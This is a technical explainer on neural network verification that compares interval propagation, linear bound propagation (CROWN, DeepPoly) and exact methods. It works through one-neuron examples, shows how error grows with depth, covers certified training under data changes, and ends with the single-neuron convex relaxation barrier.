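# Why linear-relaxation bounds overestimate neural-network sensitivity, and what it costs to tighten them

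## Sensitivity, its bounds and the linear relaxation

Neural network verification proves properties of a trained network's output for every input in a given set. Most of the work concerns small changes to the input. For example, an image classifier that recognises a photograph should still recognise it after each pixel changes by an imperceptible amount. Ordinary classifiers often fail this test, and an attacker can search for the changes that make them fail, which are called adversarial perturbations. Ruling out such failures requires a proven upper bound on how much the output can change. The fast way to compute one is linear relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit with straight lines that bound it from above and below. The resulting bound is valid but often far too high.

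### Two measures of sensitivity

The standard case is a feedforward ReLU network. It takes a vector x of d numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, and every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each coordinate. Starting from h₀ = x,

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and hₖ = ReLU(zₖ),

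and the output f(x) is the last z. Each coordinate of hₖ is a neuron, and the number entering its ReLU is its pre-activation. The neuron is on when that number is positive and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so the graph of f consists of flat pieces joined along creases.

The perturbation set B is a box around a given input x₀. It contains every x whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x₀ (‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, where the l-infinity norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate). For an image, each pixel may brighten or darken by up to ε independently of the others.

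One measure of sensitivity is the output range, the smallest interval that contains every value an output takes on B. For a classifier, the relevant output is usually a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the lower end of the margin's range is above zero for every other class, no perturbation in B changes the predicted class. A margin is a linear combination of the outputs, so a verifier can add it to the network as a final linear layer and treat it like any other output.

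The other measure is the local Lipschitz constant. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, define it for this setting as the largest value of

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖∞ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖∞

over all pairs of distinct points in B. It equals the largest norm that the network's matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, reaches in the box (with a convention for the creases, where f has no derivative). There is a global version too, which takes the pairs from the whole input space, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, treat it as the basic measure of how a network responds to perturbation. The global constant can be much larger than the local one, because a steep patch anywhere counts against it.

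Roughly, the range measures how far the output can move, and the Lipschitz constant measures how fast it can change as the input changes. If the constant is L, every output on B lies within Lε of its value at x₀, so a bound on L yields a bound on the range. A bound on the range does not yield a bound on L, because a function with many small, steep ripples has a large L but a very small range.

### Attacks from below, bounds from above

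Both quantities are maxima over infinitely many points, which can be estimated by trying some of those points. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that most worsens the output and pulls it back into B if it has left, typically from several random starts. The true maximum is at least as large as the value PGD finds, because some permitted input produces that output. But PGD can miss worse points, so its result is not an upper bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network and a handwritten eight. With ε = 0.1, the network still classified the image as an eight after 200 steps of PGD with ten restarts, but an exhaustive search found a point in the same box that the network classified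 as a two.

More sophisticated sampling doesn't give a guaranteed bound either. The CLEVER score uses extreme value theory to estimate a local Lipschitz constant from samples. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the score scales well and reflects how robust different networks are, but they don't count it as a certificate because the estimated constant can be lower than the true one.

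A guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on sensitivity. Such a bound is sound if no permitted input can violate it, so it may overestimate sensitivity but never underestimate it. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) likewise argue in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the upper bound on a Lipschitz constant is the valuable one, because it ensures that the function's variation stays small.

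An attack gives a lower limit on the share of inputs a network can be made to misclassify, and a sound bound gives an upper limit. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports a case where the exact share is also known. The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and was trained to make a linear-relaxation bound tight. At ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 13.39% of the test images, the fast linear bound failed to certify 18.32%, and an exact solver put the true figure at 14.45%. The bound's overestimate therefore made up 3.87 of the 4.93 percentage points between the attack and the bound, and errors that the attack missed made up the rest. When the exact figure is unknown, the difference between the attack and the bound is only an upper limit on the overestimate.

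In practice, verifiers use both counterexample searches and bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that first uses PGD to search for a counterexample and computes bounds only if it finds none.

### Why not compute the exact value?

Two exact methods are mixed-integer programming, which gives each undecided ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and passes the problem to a commercial solver, and Reluplex, which encodes the ReLUs for a satisfiability solver. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2018 that Reluplex could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. Solvers have improved greatly since, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists mixed-integer programming as the option that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses for smaller networks. The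 tool is built on linear bound propagation.

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers of weights, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Approximating it is also hard in the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) for any constant c > 0, where d is the length of the network's description. The guaranteed error factor therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the size of the network.

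Computing the output range is no easier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The crudest exact method lists all the flat pieces of f and checks each. A network with ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces, and the paper shows that this enumeration is essentially the best possible under the same hypothesis.

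These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy, as the MNIST network above was. They rule out any method that is fast, sound and tight on every network, which is why fast, sound methods give up tightness.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest sound method passes two numbers per neuron from layer to layer, a lower and an upper limit. Gowal and colleagues write the limits as a centre μ and a radius r. At the input the centre is x₀ and the radius is ε in every coordinate. A linear layer turns them into

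μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The absolute values appear because the worst case for each neuron pushes every incoming number to whichever end hurts most. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it acts on the two limits separately: the new lower limit is ReLU(μ′ − r′) and the new upper limit ReLU(μ′ + r′).

Computing the limits takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. The limits are sound at every layer, but they don't capture how the neurons' values vary together. On deep networks they tend to become too wide to be useful unless the network was trained for use with them.

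### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron with two linear functions instead of two numbers. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, is one version, and DeepPoly is an equivalent analysis.

Suppose for the moment that pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u are already available for each neuron, valid for every x in B. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is on throughout the box and ReLU(z) is simply z. If u ≤ 0 it is off and its output is 0. Neither case loses anything. The trouble comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. Over the interval from l to u the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and the method encloses it between two straight ones:

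αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, because the line then lies at or below 0 for negative z and at or below z for positive z. DeepPoly uses α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This is α = 1 when u > −l and α = 0 when u < −l.

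The next stage works backwards from the output. Suppose the aim is an upper bound. The output is a linear combination of the neurons in the last hidden layer, with a coefficient for each. Where the coefficient is positive, putting the neuron's upper line in its place can only raise the total. Where it is negative, multiplication reverses the inequality, so the neuron's lower line has to go in instead. The result is linear in the pre-activations of that layer, and these are by definition Wh + b of the layer before, so this substitution is exact. Now the bound is a linear combination of the neurons one layer further back, with new coefficients, and the procedure repeats until only the input is left:

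f(x) ≤ a·x + c for every x in B.

A lower bound comes from the same procedure with the two lines exchanged.

To turn this into a number one needs the maximum of a·x + c over the box, and that has a closed form. Each coordinate of x moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its coefficient, which gives

a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖₁,

the value at the centre plus ε times the l1 norm of a, the sum of its absolute coefficients. The lower bound subtracts the corresponding term. For perturbation sets based on other norms, Zhang and colleagues replace the l1 norm with the appropriate dual norm.

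The linear relaxation has an advantage over interval propagation because it takes the absolute value only once, at the end, instead of at every layer. It first adds the signed contributions of different neurons to the same input coordinate, so they can cancel.

The same procedure gives the pre-activation bounds, because each pre-activation is the output of the shorter network that precedes it. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the order of the passes in its implementation. An interval pass first identifies the neurons that are certainly stable. Backward passes from the hidden layers then tighten the bounds of the unstable neurons, and a final backward pass starts at the output. The first hidden layer needs no backward pass, because interval bounds are exact for neurons that take their inputs directly from the input box.

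According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. A full run on a network with L layers of weights needs up to L − 1 backward passes in addition to the interval pass. Passes that start deeper in the network go through more layers, so the work grows roughly with the square of the depth. A pass from a hidden layer also has to carry a separate row of coefficients for each unstable neuron in that layer. Even so, the full run takes much less computation than an exact solver. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and current tools run the same operations on graphics processors. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, keeps the interval bounds for all hidden layers and makes only the final backward pass, but its bounds are less precise.

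The construction is sound because every replacement preserves the inequality. LeCates and Wu note that the leading tools generally use floating-point arithmetic, so the guarantee holds only up to rounding error.

### One neuron, worked through

The smallest interesting case has one ReLU and a direct connection from input to output:

y = x + 1 − 2 ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The input interval has centre x₀ = 0 and radius ε = 1. The neuron is off for negative x, where y = 1 + x, and on for positive x, where y = 1 − x. The graph is a tent with its peak at (0, 1), so the true range of y is [0, 1] and the local Lipschitz constant is 1.

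Interval propagation gives x + 1 the range [0, 2] and the neuron the range [0, 1]. Multiplying the neuron's range by −2 gives [−2, 0], so the sum has the range [−2, 2], which is four times as wide as the true range. The sum could equal −2 only if x were −1 in the first term and 1 in the second.

For the linear method, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper chord is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line is αx. The neuron's coefficient is −2. The lower bound on y therefore uses the chord:

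y ≥ x + 1 − 2(x + 1)/2 = 0,

which is exact. The upper bound uses the lower line:

y ≤ x + 1 − 2αx = 1 + (1 − 2α)x.

With α = 0 this is 1 + x, which reaches 2 at x = 1. With α = 1 it is 1 − x, which reaches 2 at x = −1. Either way the linear bounds are [0, 2], half as wide as the interval result and twice as wide as the truth. (The area rule is no help, since −l and u are equal; a slope between the two would do better.)

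Even the exact Lipschitz constant gives the same interval, [0, 2]. At the centre y is 1, and a constant of 1 allows it to move by 1 in either direction. The constant doesn't specify the direction of the slope, so the interval includes values above 1 even though the centre is the peak of the tent and y can only decrease from there.

### What a loose bound costs

Suppose a specification requires y to stay below 1.5. The small network satisfies it comfortably, but the linear bound of 2 is too loose to prove this. A verifier that relies only on the bound must return "unknown", as it would for an unsafe network, so the user cannot tell whether the network is safe.

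This can happen to a large share of the inputs on real networks. Salman and colleagues also tested an MNIST network of the same shape trained with PGD attacks, again at ε = 0.1. An exact solver with a limit of one hour proved the network both correct and robust on about 66% of the test images, while the fast linear bound proved this for about 29%. The fast bound therefore failed to verify at least 37% of the test images for which a proof existed.

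When a user needs a numerical bound rather than a yes-or-no answer, any overestimate adds to the safety margin. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the worst reconstruction error of a neural decoder that recovers images from a noisy radio signal. The certified upper bound on the mean absolute error was 0.128, while the worst error observed in transmissions between two actual radios was 0.082. If the radio noise stayed within the certified region, the true worst case lies between these numbers, and the bound is at most 1.56 times too high. An engineer who wants the guarantee still has to design for an error of 0.128.

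## Error at one neuron and its growth through the layers

Linear bound propagation introduces error only at unstable neurons, since every other step is exact. The overestimate comes entirely from the gap between the ReLU graph and the two straight lines that bound it. This gap is easy to calculate for one neuron, but its size depends on pre-activation bounds from earlier layers, which already contain errors.

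### The triangle

The upper line of an unstable neuron, the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), meets the graph of ReLU at both ends and lies furthest above it at the kink, z = 0, where the distance is

h = −lu/(u − l).

The chord and the graph enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base lies on the horizontal axis and has length −l, and its height is u, so its area is −lu/2. This triangle, called the triangle relaxation, is the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

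The height h is at most the smaller of u and −l, and at least half of it. A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero therefore adds very little error. With l = −0.01 and u = 1, the height is about 0.0099, compared with 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1. When l or u reaches zero, the neuron becomes stable, and both the height and the area are zero.

Backward substitution can't use the bent lower edge of the triangle, because it needs a single line αz. That line is exact at z = 0 and lies below the graph on either side, by −αl at the left end and by (1 − α)u at the right end. So the upper line is worst in the middle of the interval and the lower line is worst at the ends. The area between the two lines is

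(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2,

which gives u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1. The area changes linearly with α, so the smallest value always occurs at one of these two slopes. This is why DeepPoly's rule of taking the smaller area only has to compare u with −l.

For l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle has area 1.5. The smaller-area rule picks a lower bound with slope 1, which leaves an area of 2, where slope 0 would leave 6. The rule always leaves between one and two times the area of the triangle, and the factor is two when u = −l. Interval propagation, as Le and colleagues illustrate, allows every combination of input and output in a rectangle, which here has area 12.

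The rule is only a heuristic, because area weights every value of z equally, while the output bound depends on one worst input and on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. When u = −l, every slope leaves the same area, but the resulting output bounds can differ greatly. Methods that optimise the slopes exploit this difference.

Doubling both l and u doubles the height and quadruples the area. The height is the better measure of the error because it has the same units as the output.

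### How the error feeds back

The computed bounds l and u may be wider than the neuron's true range. LeCates and Wu note that with tighter bounds, fewer neurons count as unstable and the relaxation of each remaining one covers a smaller area. When the bounds are loose, a neuron that never switches may have to be treated as unstable, and a neuron that does switch gets a larger triangle. Both effects loosen the next layer's bounds, which enlarges the triangles there too.

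The one-neuron network y = x + 1 − 2 ReLU(x), whose graph over [−1, 1] is a tent, shows this well. Its true range is [0, 1], and linear bounds with slope 0 or 1 give [0, 2]. Now rescale the output to v = 2y − 1 and feed it into a second copy:

w = v + 1 − 2 ReLU(v).

Since y really lies in [0, 1], v lies in [−1, 1] and the true range of w is again [0, 1]. But the computed bounds on y put v in [−1, 3]. The second neuron therefore has l = −1 and u = 3, its chord is 3(v + 1)/4, and the area rule gives it slope 1. For the lower bound the chord goes in:

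w ≥ v + 1 − 3(v + 1)/2 = −(v + 1)/2.

The coefficient of v is negative, so the next substitution needs an upper bound on v. With slope 0 at the first neuron this is v ≤ 2x + 1, hence w ≥ −(x + 1), which falls to −2 at x = 1. (Slope 1 gives the same value at x = −1.) For the upper bound the lower line goes in:

w ≤ v + 1 − 2v = 1 − v,

and because v ≥ −1, this reaches 2. The computed range is [−2, 2]. Its width has gone from 2 to 4 while the true width has stayed at 1. Interval propagation does much worse and gives [−10, 4].

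If the second neuron had received the correct pre-activation bounds, [−1, 1], its chord would be (v + 1)/2 and the lower bound would be v + 1 − (v + 1) = 0, which is exact. The upper bound would still be 2. The error at the lower end is therefore entirely feedback from the overestimate of v, while the error at the upper end comes from the fixed lower slopes.

A third copy gives [−4, 4] and a fourth gives [−8, 8], so a chain of k copies has a computed range of width 2ᵏ and a true range of width 1. The local Lipschitz constant of the chain is 2ᵏ⁻¹, because each added copy folds the graph again and doubles its steepness. With the slopes used here for the linear bounds, they give exactly the same interval as this constant applied at the centre of the input box.

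As a precaution, a verifier can keep every valid bound and use the tightest, which adds little computation. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analyses a scheme of this kind, IBP-Lin, which can intersect the interval bounds with the linear bounds at each layer. The resulting bounds are never looser than the interval bounds, but the intersection doesn't help in the chain, where the linear bounds are already tighter.

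### An exact formula for the distance between the bounds

If the upper and lower lines at every neuron are parallel, the accumulated error has an exact formula. Suppose a neuron's activation σ satisfies

sz + b₁ ≤ σ(z) ≤ sz + b₂,

and let β = b₂ − b₁ be the vertical distance between the lines. When backward substitution reaches this neuron with coefficient λ, it adds λsz to both the upper bound and the lower bound on the output. Only the constants differ: the upper bound takes whichever of λb₁ and λb₂ is larger, the lower bound takes the other, and the difference is |λ|β. Both bounds then carry identical coefficients into the previous layer, where the same thing happens. At the input, the upper bound U(x) and the lower bound L(x) are therefore parallel too, and

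U(x) − L(x) = Σ |λ|β,

summed over all neurons in all layers.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) proves this identity for networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form, which makes their range easy to bound. It uses the identity in a method for finding all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. The theorem requires each neuron's two lines to share one slope and to be valid on an interval that contains the neuron's pre-activation for every input in the region. The polynomials matter only for computing b₁ and b₂, so the same algebra applies to ReLU. For ReLU, the shared slope must be the chord's, u/(u − l), and the lower line passes through the origin. The distance β is then the triangle's height, −lu/(u − l), and stable neurons contribute nothing.

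The identity does not apply to DeepPoly's choice of slopes, because a chord of slope u/(u − l) is not parallel to a lower line of slope 0 or 1. The upper and lower bounds on the output then have different coefficients, so the distance between them varies with x.

Even with parallel lines, the sum Σ |λ|β is only an upper limit on the overestimate, which may be much smaller. At the input where U is largest, the true output is at least L, so the computed maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most Σ |λ|β. The same holds for the minimum. In the tent network, the neuron has λ = −2 and β = 1/2, so the bounds lie 1 apart for every x. But they are the constants 0 and 1, which happen to be the exact range, so the overestimate is zero.

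Depth affects the sum in two ways. An early neuron's coefficient λ is computed from the weights and slopes of all later layers, so large weights in those layers magnify the neuron's error. A late neuron's distance β depends on pre-activation bounds that include the errors of all earlier layers. The formula also gives each neuron's share of the total, and Albool and Shoukry use these shares to decide where splitting the problem would help most.

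Smooth activations and ReLU respond differently to a narrower interval. Albool and Shoukry show that, for their polynomials, β is at most a constant times the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval divides the error by about four. ReLU has a kink at zero, and halving both l and u gives the same shape at half the scale, so β only halves. If the narrower interval no longer contains zero, the error disappears.

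### Radius, width and depth

The effect of the perturbation radius ε is easiest to see in the first hidden layer. Let c be a neuron's pre-activation at the centre of the box, and let r = ε‖w‖₁ be the most it can move, where w is the neuron's row of weights. Then l = c − r and u = c + r, and the triangle's height is

(r² − c²)/(2r) when |c| < r,

and zero otherwise. A neuron with c = 0.5 contributes nothing until r exceeds 0.5. At r = 1 its height is 0.375, and at r = 2 it is about 0.94.

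A larger radius therefore makes more neurons unstable and raises the triangle of each. Suppose the values of c are spread evenly around zero and all neurons have the same r. The number of unstable neurons is then proportional to r and the average height of their triangles is r/3, so the sum of the heights grows with the square of ε. While ε is small, the true output range typically grows only in proportion to ε, so the relative error also increases. Once nearly all neurons are unstable, the growth in the first layer slows to roughly linear, but deeper layers start from pre-activation bounds that have already widened by more than the radius did.

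*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that bound propagation typically becomes less effective at larger radii, even when strengthened by case splitting and extra constraints. It gives the same two reasons, a rapidly growing number of unstable neurons and looser relaxations.

Many of these neurons hardly ever switch. Albool and Shoukry compare the width of a pre-activation interval with the spread of the values inside it when inputs are drawn uniformly from the box. For d inputs, the standard deviation is smaller than the width by a factor between √12 and √(12d), which is about 3.5 to 97 for an image of 784 pixels. Almost all inputs therefore give values in a narrow central part of the interval, and a neuron can count as unstable because of a few corners of the box. A guarantee has to cover those corners, but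 different neurons usually reach their extremes at different corners, and a method that bounds each neuron separately allows them all to reach their extremes at once.

Chiu and colleagues distinguish geometric loss, which comes from using too large a set of pre-activations, from functional loss, which comes from the lines drawn over that set. The two losses have different remedies. The paper shows that for one layer and a given box of pre-activations, the best choice of lower slopes removes the functional loss, leaving only geometric loss. In the first copy of the tent network, the interval [−1, 1] is exact, so all of the error is functional, whereas the second copy starts with an interval twice as wide as it should be.

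Geometric loss can grow with the width of a layer. This is clearest when the perturbation set is a ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the change. If a layer's pre-activations fill a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for a layer of 100 neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that the resulting linear relaxation can be looser by a factor of up to √n when the ball is centred at zero. For example, the minimum of −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1 is −√2, but the function equals −2 at (1, 1), a corner of the surrounding square.

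The same loss can occur before the first neuron if the input set is too large. Le and colleagues measured this on their decoder for images sent by radio. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates every received symbol by the same angle, but separate intervals for the symbols would allow each one to rotate differently. Describing the shared rotation with two variables instead reduced the median certified error of their large model from 0.46 to 0.27. The network and the physical disturbance were unchanged, so the whole 41% reduction came from removing inputs that could never occur.

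The theory of how error grows with depth is most explicit for interval propagation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the growth of the interval width over k layers as O(ρᵏ), where ρ is the spectral radius of |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. For example, if a layer has n inputs and independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n, multiplying by W roughly preserves the length of a typical vector but multiplies interval widths by about √(2n/π). For n = 100, the widths grow by a factor of about 8 per linear layer, before any ReLU reduces them.

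Linear bound propagation avoids this growth in purely linear parts of a network, but the growth returns when a verifier takes its pre-activation bounds from interval propagation, as CROWN-IBP does. The same paper describes using interval propagation in this way for networks spread across several graphics processors. Splitting the weight matrices between processors saves memory, but communicating the intermediate bounds exactly would cancel part of the saving, so the implementation computes them by interval propagation. On deep models, its bounds are worse than those of an alternative that stores the network in pieces and still computes the intermediate bounds by linear propagation.

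None of these quantities alone determines the error. Tang studied how the gap between linear bounds and the exact value depends on weights, dimensions, number of layers and the parameters of the relaxation, and concluded that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network. The formula Σ |λ|β suggests why, since two networks of the same size can have very different coefficients and numbers of unstable neurons, and training can reduce both.

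### The same accumulation during training

Training a network is also a long sequence of computations, and bounds on it loosen in a similar way. The uncertain input is the training data, because someone may have tampered with a few examples or a person may ask for theirs to be deleted. Abstract Gradient Training computes a guaranteed bound on how far such changes could shift a trained model's prediction. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to privacy, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to a general framework.

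The method tracks an interval for every weight of the network, which must contain the value that the weight would have after training on any permitted version of the data. The intervals start with zero width, since the initial weights, the order of the examples and the training settings are all fixed. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Interval propagation bounds the network's output on each example in the batch, with intervals for the weights as well as the activations.
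2. A backward pass in interval arithmetic bounds the gradient of the loss for each example.
3. An aggregation rule bounds the average gradient over the batch when up to n examples may differ.
4. The method subtracts the learning rate times this average from the weights, again in interval arithmetic.

The aggregation rule depends on which changes to the data are allowed. If n examples may be removed from a batch of b, the upper limit on the average gradient for a given weight is the average of the b − n largest upper limits among the examples. The rule selects these examples separately for each weight, although a real deletion removes the same examples for all weights. If arbitrary new examples may replace old ones, training must clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, because a single new example could otherwise have an unlimited gradient. With clipping, n new examples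 can add at most nκ to each entry of the sum.

The fourth part guarantees that the intervals never shrink. With learning rate η, the new upper limit of a weight is its old upper limit minus η times the lower limit of the gradient, and the new lower limit is the old lower limit minus η times the upper limit of the gradient. The interval therefore widens by η times the width of the gradient's interval. In real training, the range of possible weights may narrow instead. For the loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ and each step multiplies θ by 1 − η, so different starting values move closer together. Interval arithmetic treats the weight and its gradient as independent, although they are the same number, and so multiplies the width by 1 + η. After ten steps with η = 0.1, the true width has fallen to 35% of its initial value and the computed width has risen to 259%.

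Sosnin and colleagues measured the error on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained a classifier with ten parameters on 128 points in the plane and allowed one training label to be wrong. They compared intervals with a linear program and with a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which represents the training steps exactly. They also varied how many batches each program covered before they converted its result back to intervals. The widths below are totals over the ten parameters.

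| Method | Batches covered at once | Total width | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear program | 14 (all) | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact program | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact program | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact program | 14 (all) | 15.3 | 3,240 |

For every parameter, some actual label flip reaches each end of the exact bounds, so 15.3 is the true width and the intervals overestimate it by a factor of 22. In the third row, the program made no error within a batch but passed only a box of separate intervals to the next one, and after 14 batches the result was still 13 times too wide. Most of the looseness on this problem came from discarding the relations between parameters after each step. Computing the exact bounds took nearly 1,500 times as long as the interval method for a model with ten parameters.

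On a larger regression task, predicting household electricity use, Sosnin and colleagues used only interval bounds. Guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks and for higher learning rates. Larger batches gave tighter bounds because the n altered examples made up a smaller share of each batch. Abstract Gradient Training also works poorly with several classes, because the interval bounds on the usual loss function are loose. On MNIST with flipped labels, an older defence that trains an ensemble of 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees in every case tested, but it took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training.

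Wicker and colleagues used the bounds for differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence what a system releases. A system can achieve this by adding random noise to each prediction, in proportion to the prediction's sensitivity to the training data. The simplest choice is the global sensitivity, the largest change possible for any dataset. For a yes-or-no label it is 1. The local sensitivity for the actual dataset is often 0, because no permitted change to k examples would alter the label. The noise can't simply follow the local value, which would itself leak information about the data, so the researchers bound a smoothed version by

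exp(−2βk*),

where k* is the smallest number of changes for which the method fails to prove that the label stays the same. (β is here a constant set by the privacy requirement.)

In one test, a small network classified film reviews with nearly 80% accuracy, using numerical representations produced by GPT-2, an early language model. Some predictions were provably unaffected by up to 50 changed examples. Training took about 55 seconds, compared with 25 without the bounds. The guarantees weakened as training went on, as expected if each step widens the bounds.

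How much this helps depends on the input. On a toy dataset with two overlapping groups of points, Wicker and colleagues set the privacy parameters to ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which makes 2β about 0.082. A prediction certified for 50 changes would have a smoothed sensitivity of at most 0.017. The bound was close to the global value of 1 near the decision boundary and fell exponentially with distance from it.

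The sensitivity bound stays high near the decision threshold for two reasons. First, the label has no intermediate values, so if changing a single example can flip it, the true local sensitivity is 1 and no valid bound can be lower. Second, loose intervals widen the region where the bound is high, because the certificate fails wherever the computed output interval crosses the threshold, even if no permitted dataset would change the label. When Sosnin and colleagues used the exact parameter bounds on their small problem, the uncertified region was only slightly larger than the region that real label flips could affect. With parameter intervals 22 times wider, far more predictions could go uncertified even though no permitted dataset would change them.

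For an input that can't be certified against even one change, k* is 1 and the smoothed bound is 0.92. The noise formula for this bound has an extra factor of two, so the system would have to add 1.84 times as much noise as it would with the global sensitivity, and the form of privacy would be slightly weaker.

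## What is lost when neurons are relaxed one at a time

Choosing better lines reduces the error at each neuron, but some overestimate can remain even with the best lines. The neurons in a layer all receive the same input, so only some combinations of their values can occur. Relaxing each neuron separately gives each one a valid range but also allows combinations that no input produces.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate this loss with the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1. Its two neurons always have equal values, so the output is 0. But at x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows each neuron any value from 0 to 1/2. Taking 1/2 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives an output of 1/2, and the reverse gives −1/2. The computed range is therefore [−1/2, 1/2]. A relaxation that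 covers both neurons together can include the constraint that they are equal, which reduces the computed range to exactly 0.

Some of the error described so far has a different cause. In the chain of tent networks, the computed range doubled with each copy entirely because the method used a single, badly chosen lower line at each neuron. The full triangle relaxation is exact there at every depth. It keeps both lower edges of the triangle, so the first copy satisfies both y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 1 − x, which gives y ≤ 1. The next copy then starts from correct pre-activation bounds, and the same argument applies.

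Relaxing the two neurons in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) together helps because their pre-activations are always equal, so they lie on the diagonal of a square. If the pre-activations could take any pair of values in the square, two separate triangles would already form the smallest convex region for the pair. Salman and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole layer whose pre-activations can take any values in a box. The remaining loss is therefore the geometric loss described earlier, which comes from the box.

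### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues start from the exact verification problem, which is to minimise a margin over all the values in the network, subject to the linear and ReLU equations that relate them. They then replace each ReLU equation with two inequalities that bound the ReLU's output below by a convex function and above by a concave one. Different choices of these functions give known methods. Parallel lines give Fast-Lin and DeepZ, while lines with different slopes give CROWN and DeepPoly. Interval propagation also fits the framework.

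For ReLU, the tightest single-neuron relaxation is the triangle, which makes the relaxed problem a linear program. The pre-activation bounds come from solving the same kind of program twice for each hidden neuron, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. No method in the framework can give a tighter bound than this program's optimum. This limit is the single-neuron barrier. It applies only when neurons are relaxed separately, so relaxing the whole network at once could give a tighter bound. The framework excludes exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations, bounds computed from Lipschitz constants, and constraints that link several neurons.

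Dual methods seemed to offer a way around the barrier. A dual method multiplies the violation of each equation in the problem by a chosen number, called a multiplier, and adds the results to the objective. For any multipliers, the minimum of the new objective is a lower bound on the true minimum, and the method searches for the multipliers that make this bound highest. Dvijotham and colleagues had applied the idea to the original problem, with the real ReLUs, so their bound might have been tighter than one from any relaxation.

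Salman and colleagues prove that its best value is exactly the optimum of the triangle relaxation. With the multipliers fixed, the problem splits into a separate minimisation for each neuron, of the form

minimise μz − λ ReLU(z) over l ≤ z ≤ u.

This expression is linear in the point (z, ReLU(z)). A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing the set, and for the graph of ReLU that region is the triangle. So the dual bound implicitly includes the triangle relaxation. The result also holds for sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows. A second theorem shows that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum, so using the dual there doesn't tighten the bound either.

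### Measuring the barrier

To measure how much this matters on real networks, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines, because every hidden neuron needs its own programs. They estimate that a network of 10,000 neurons needs about 10,000 programs per image, and that at ten seconds each, ten images would take one processor more than eleven days.

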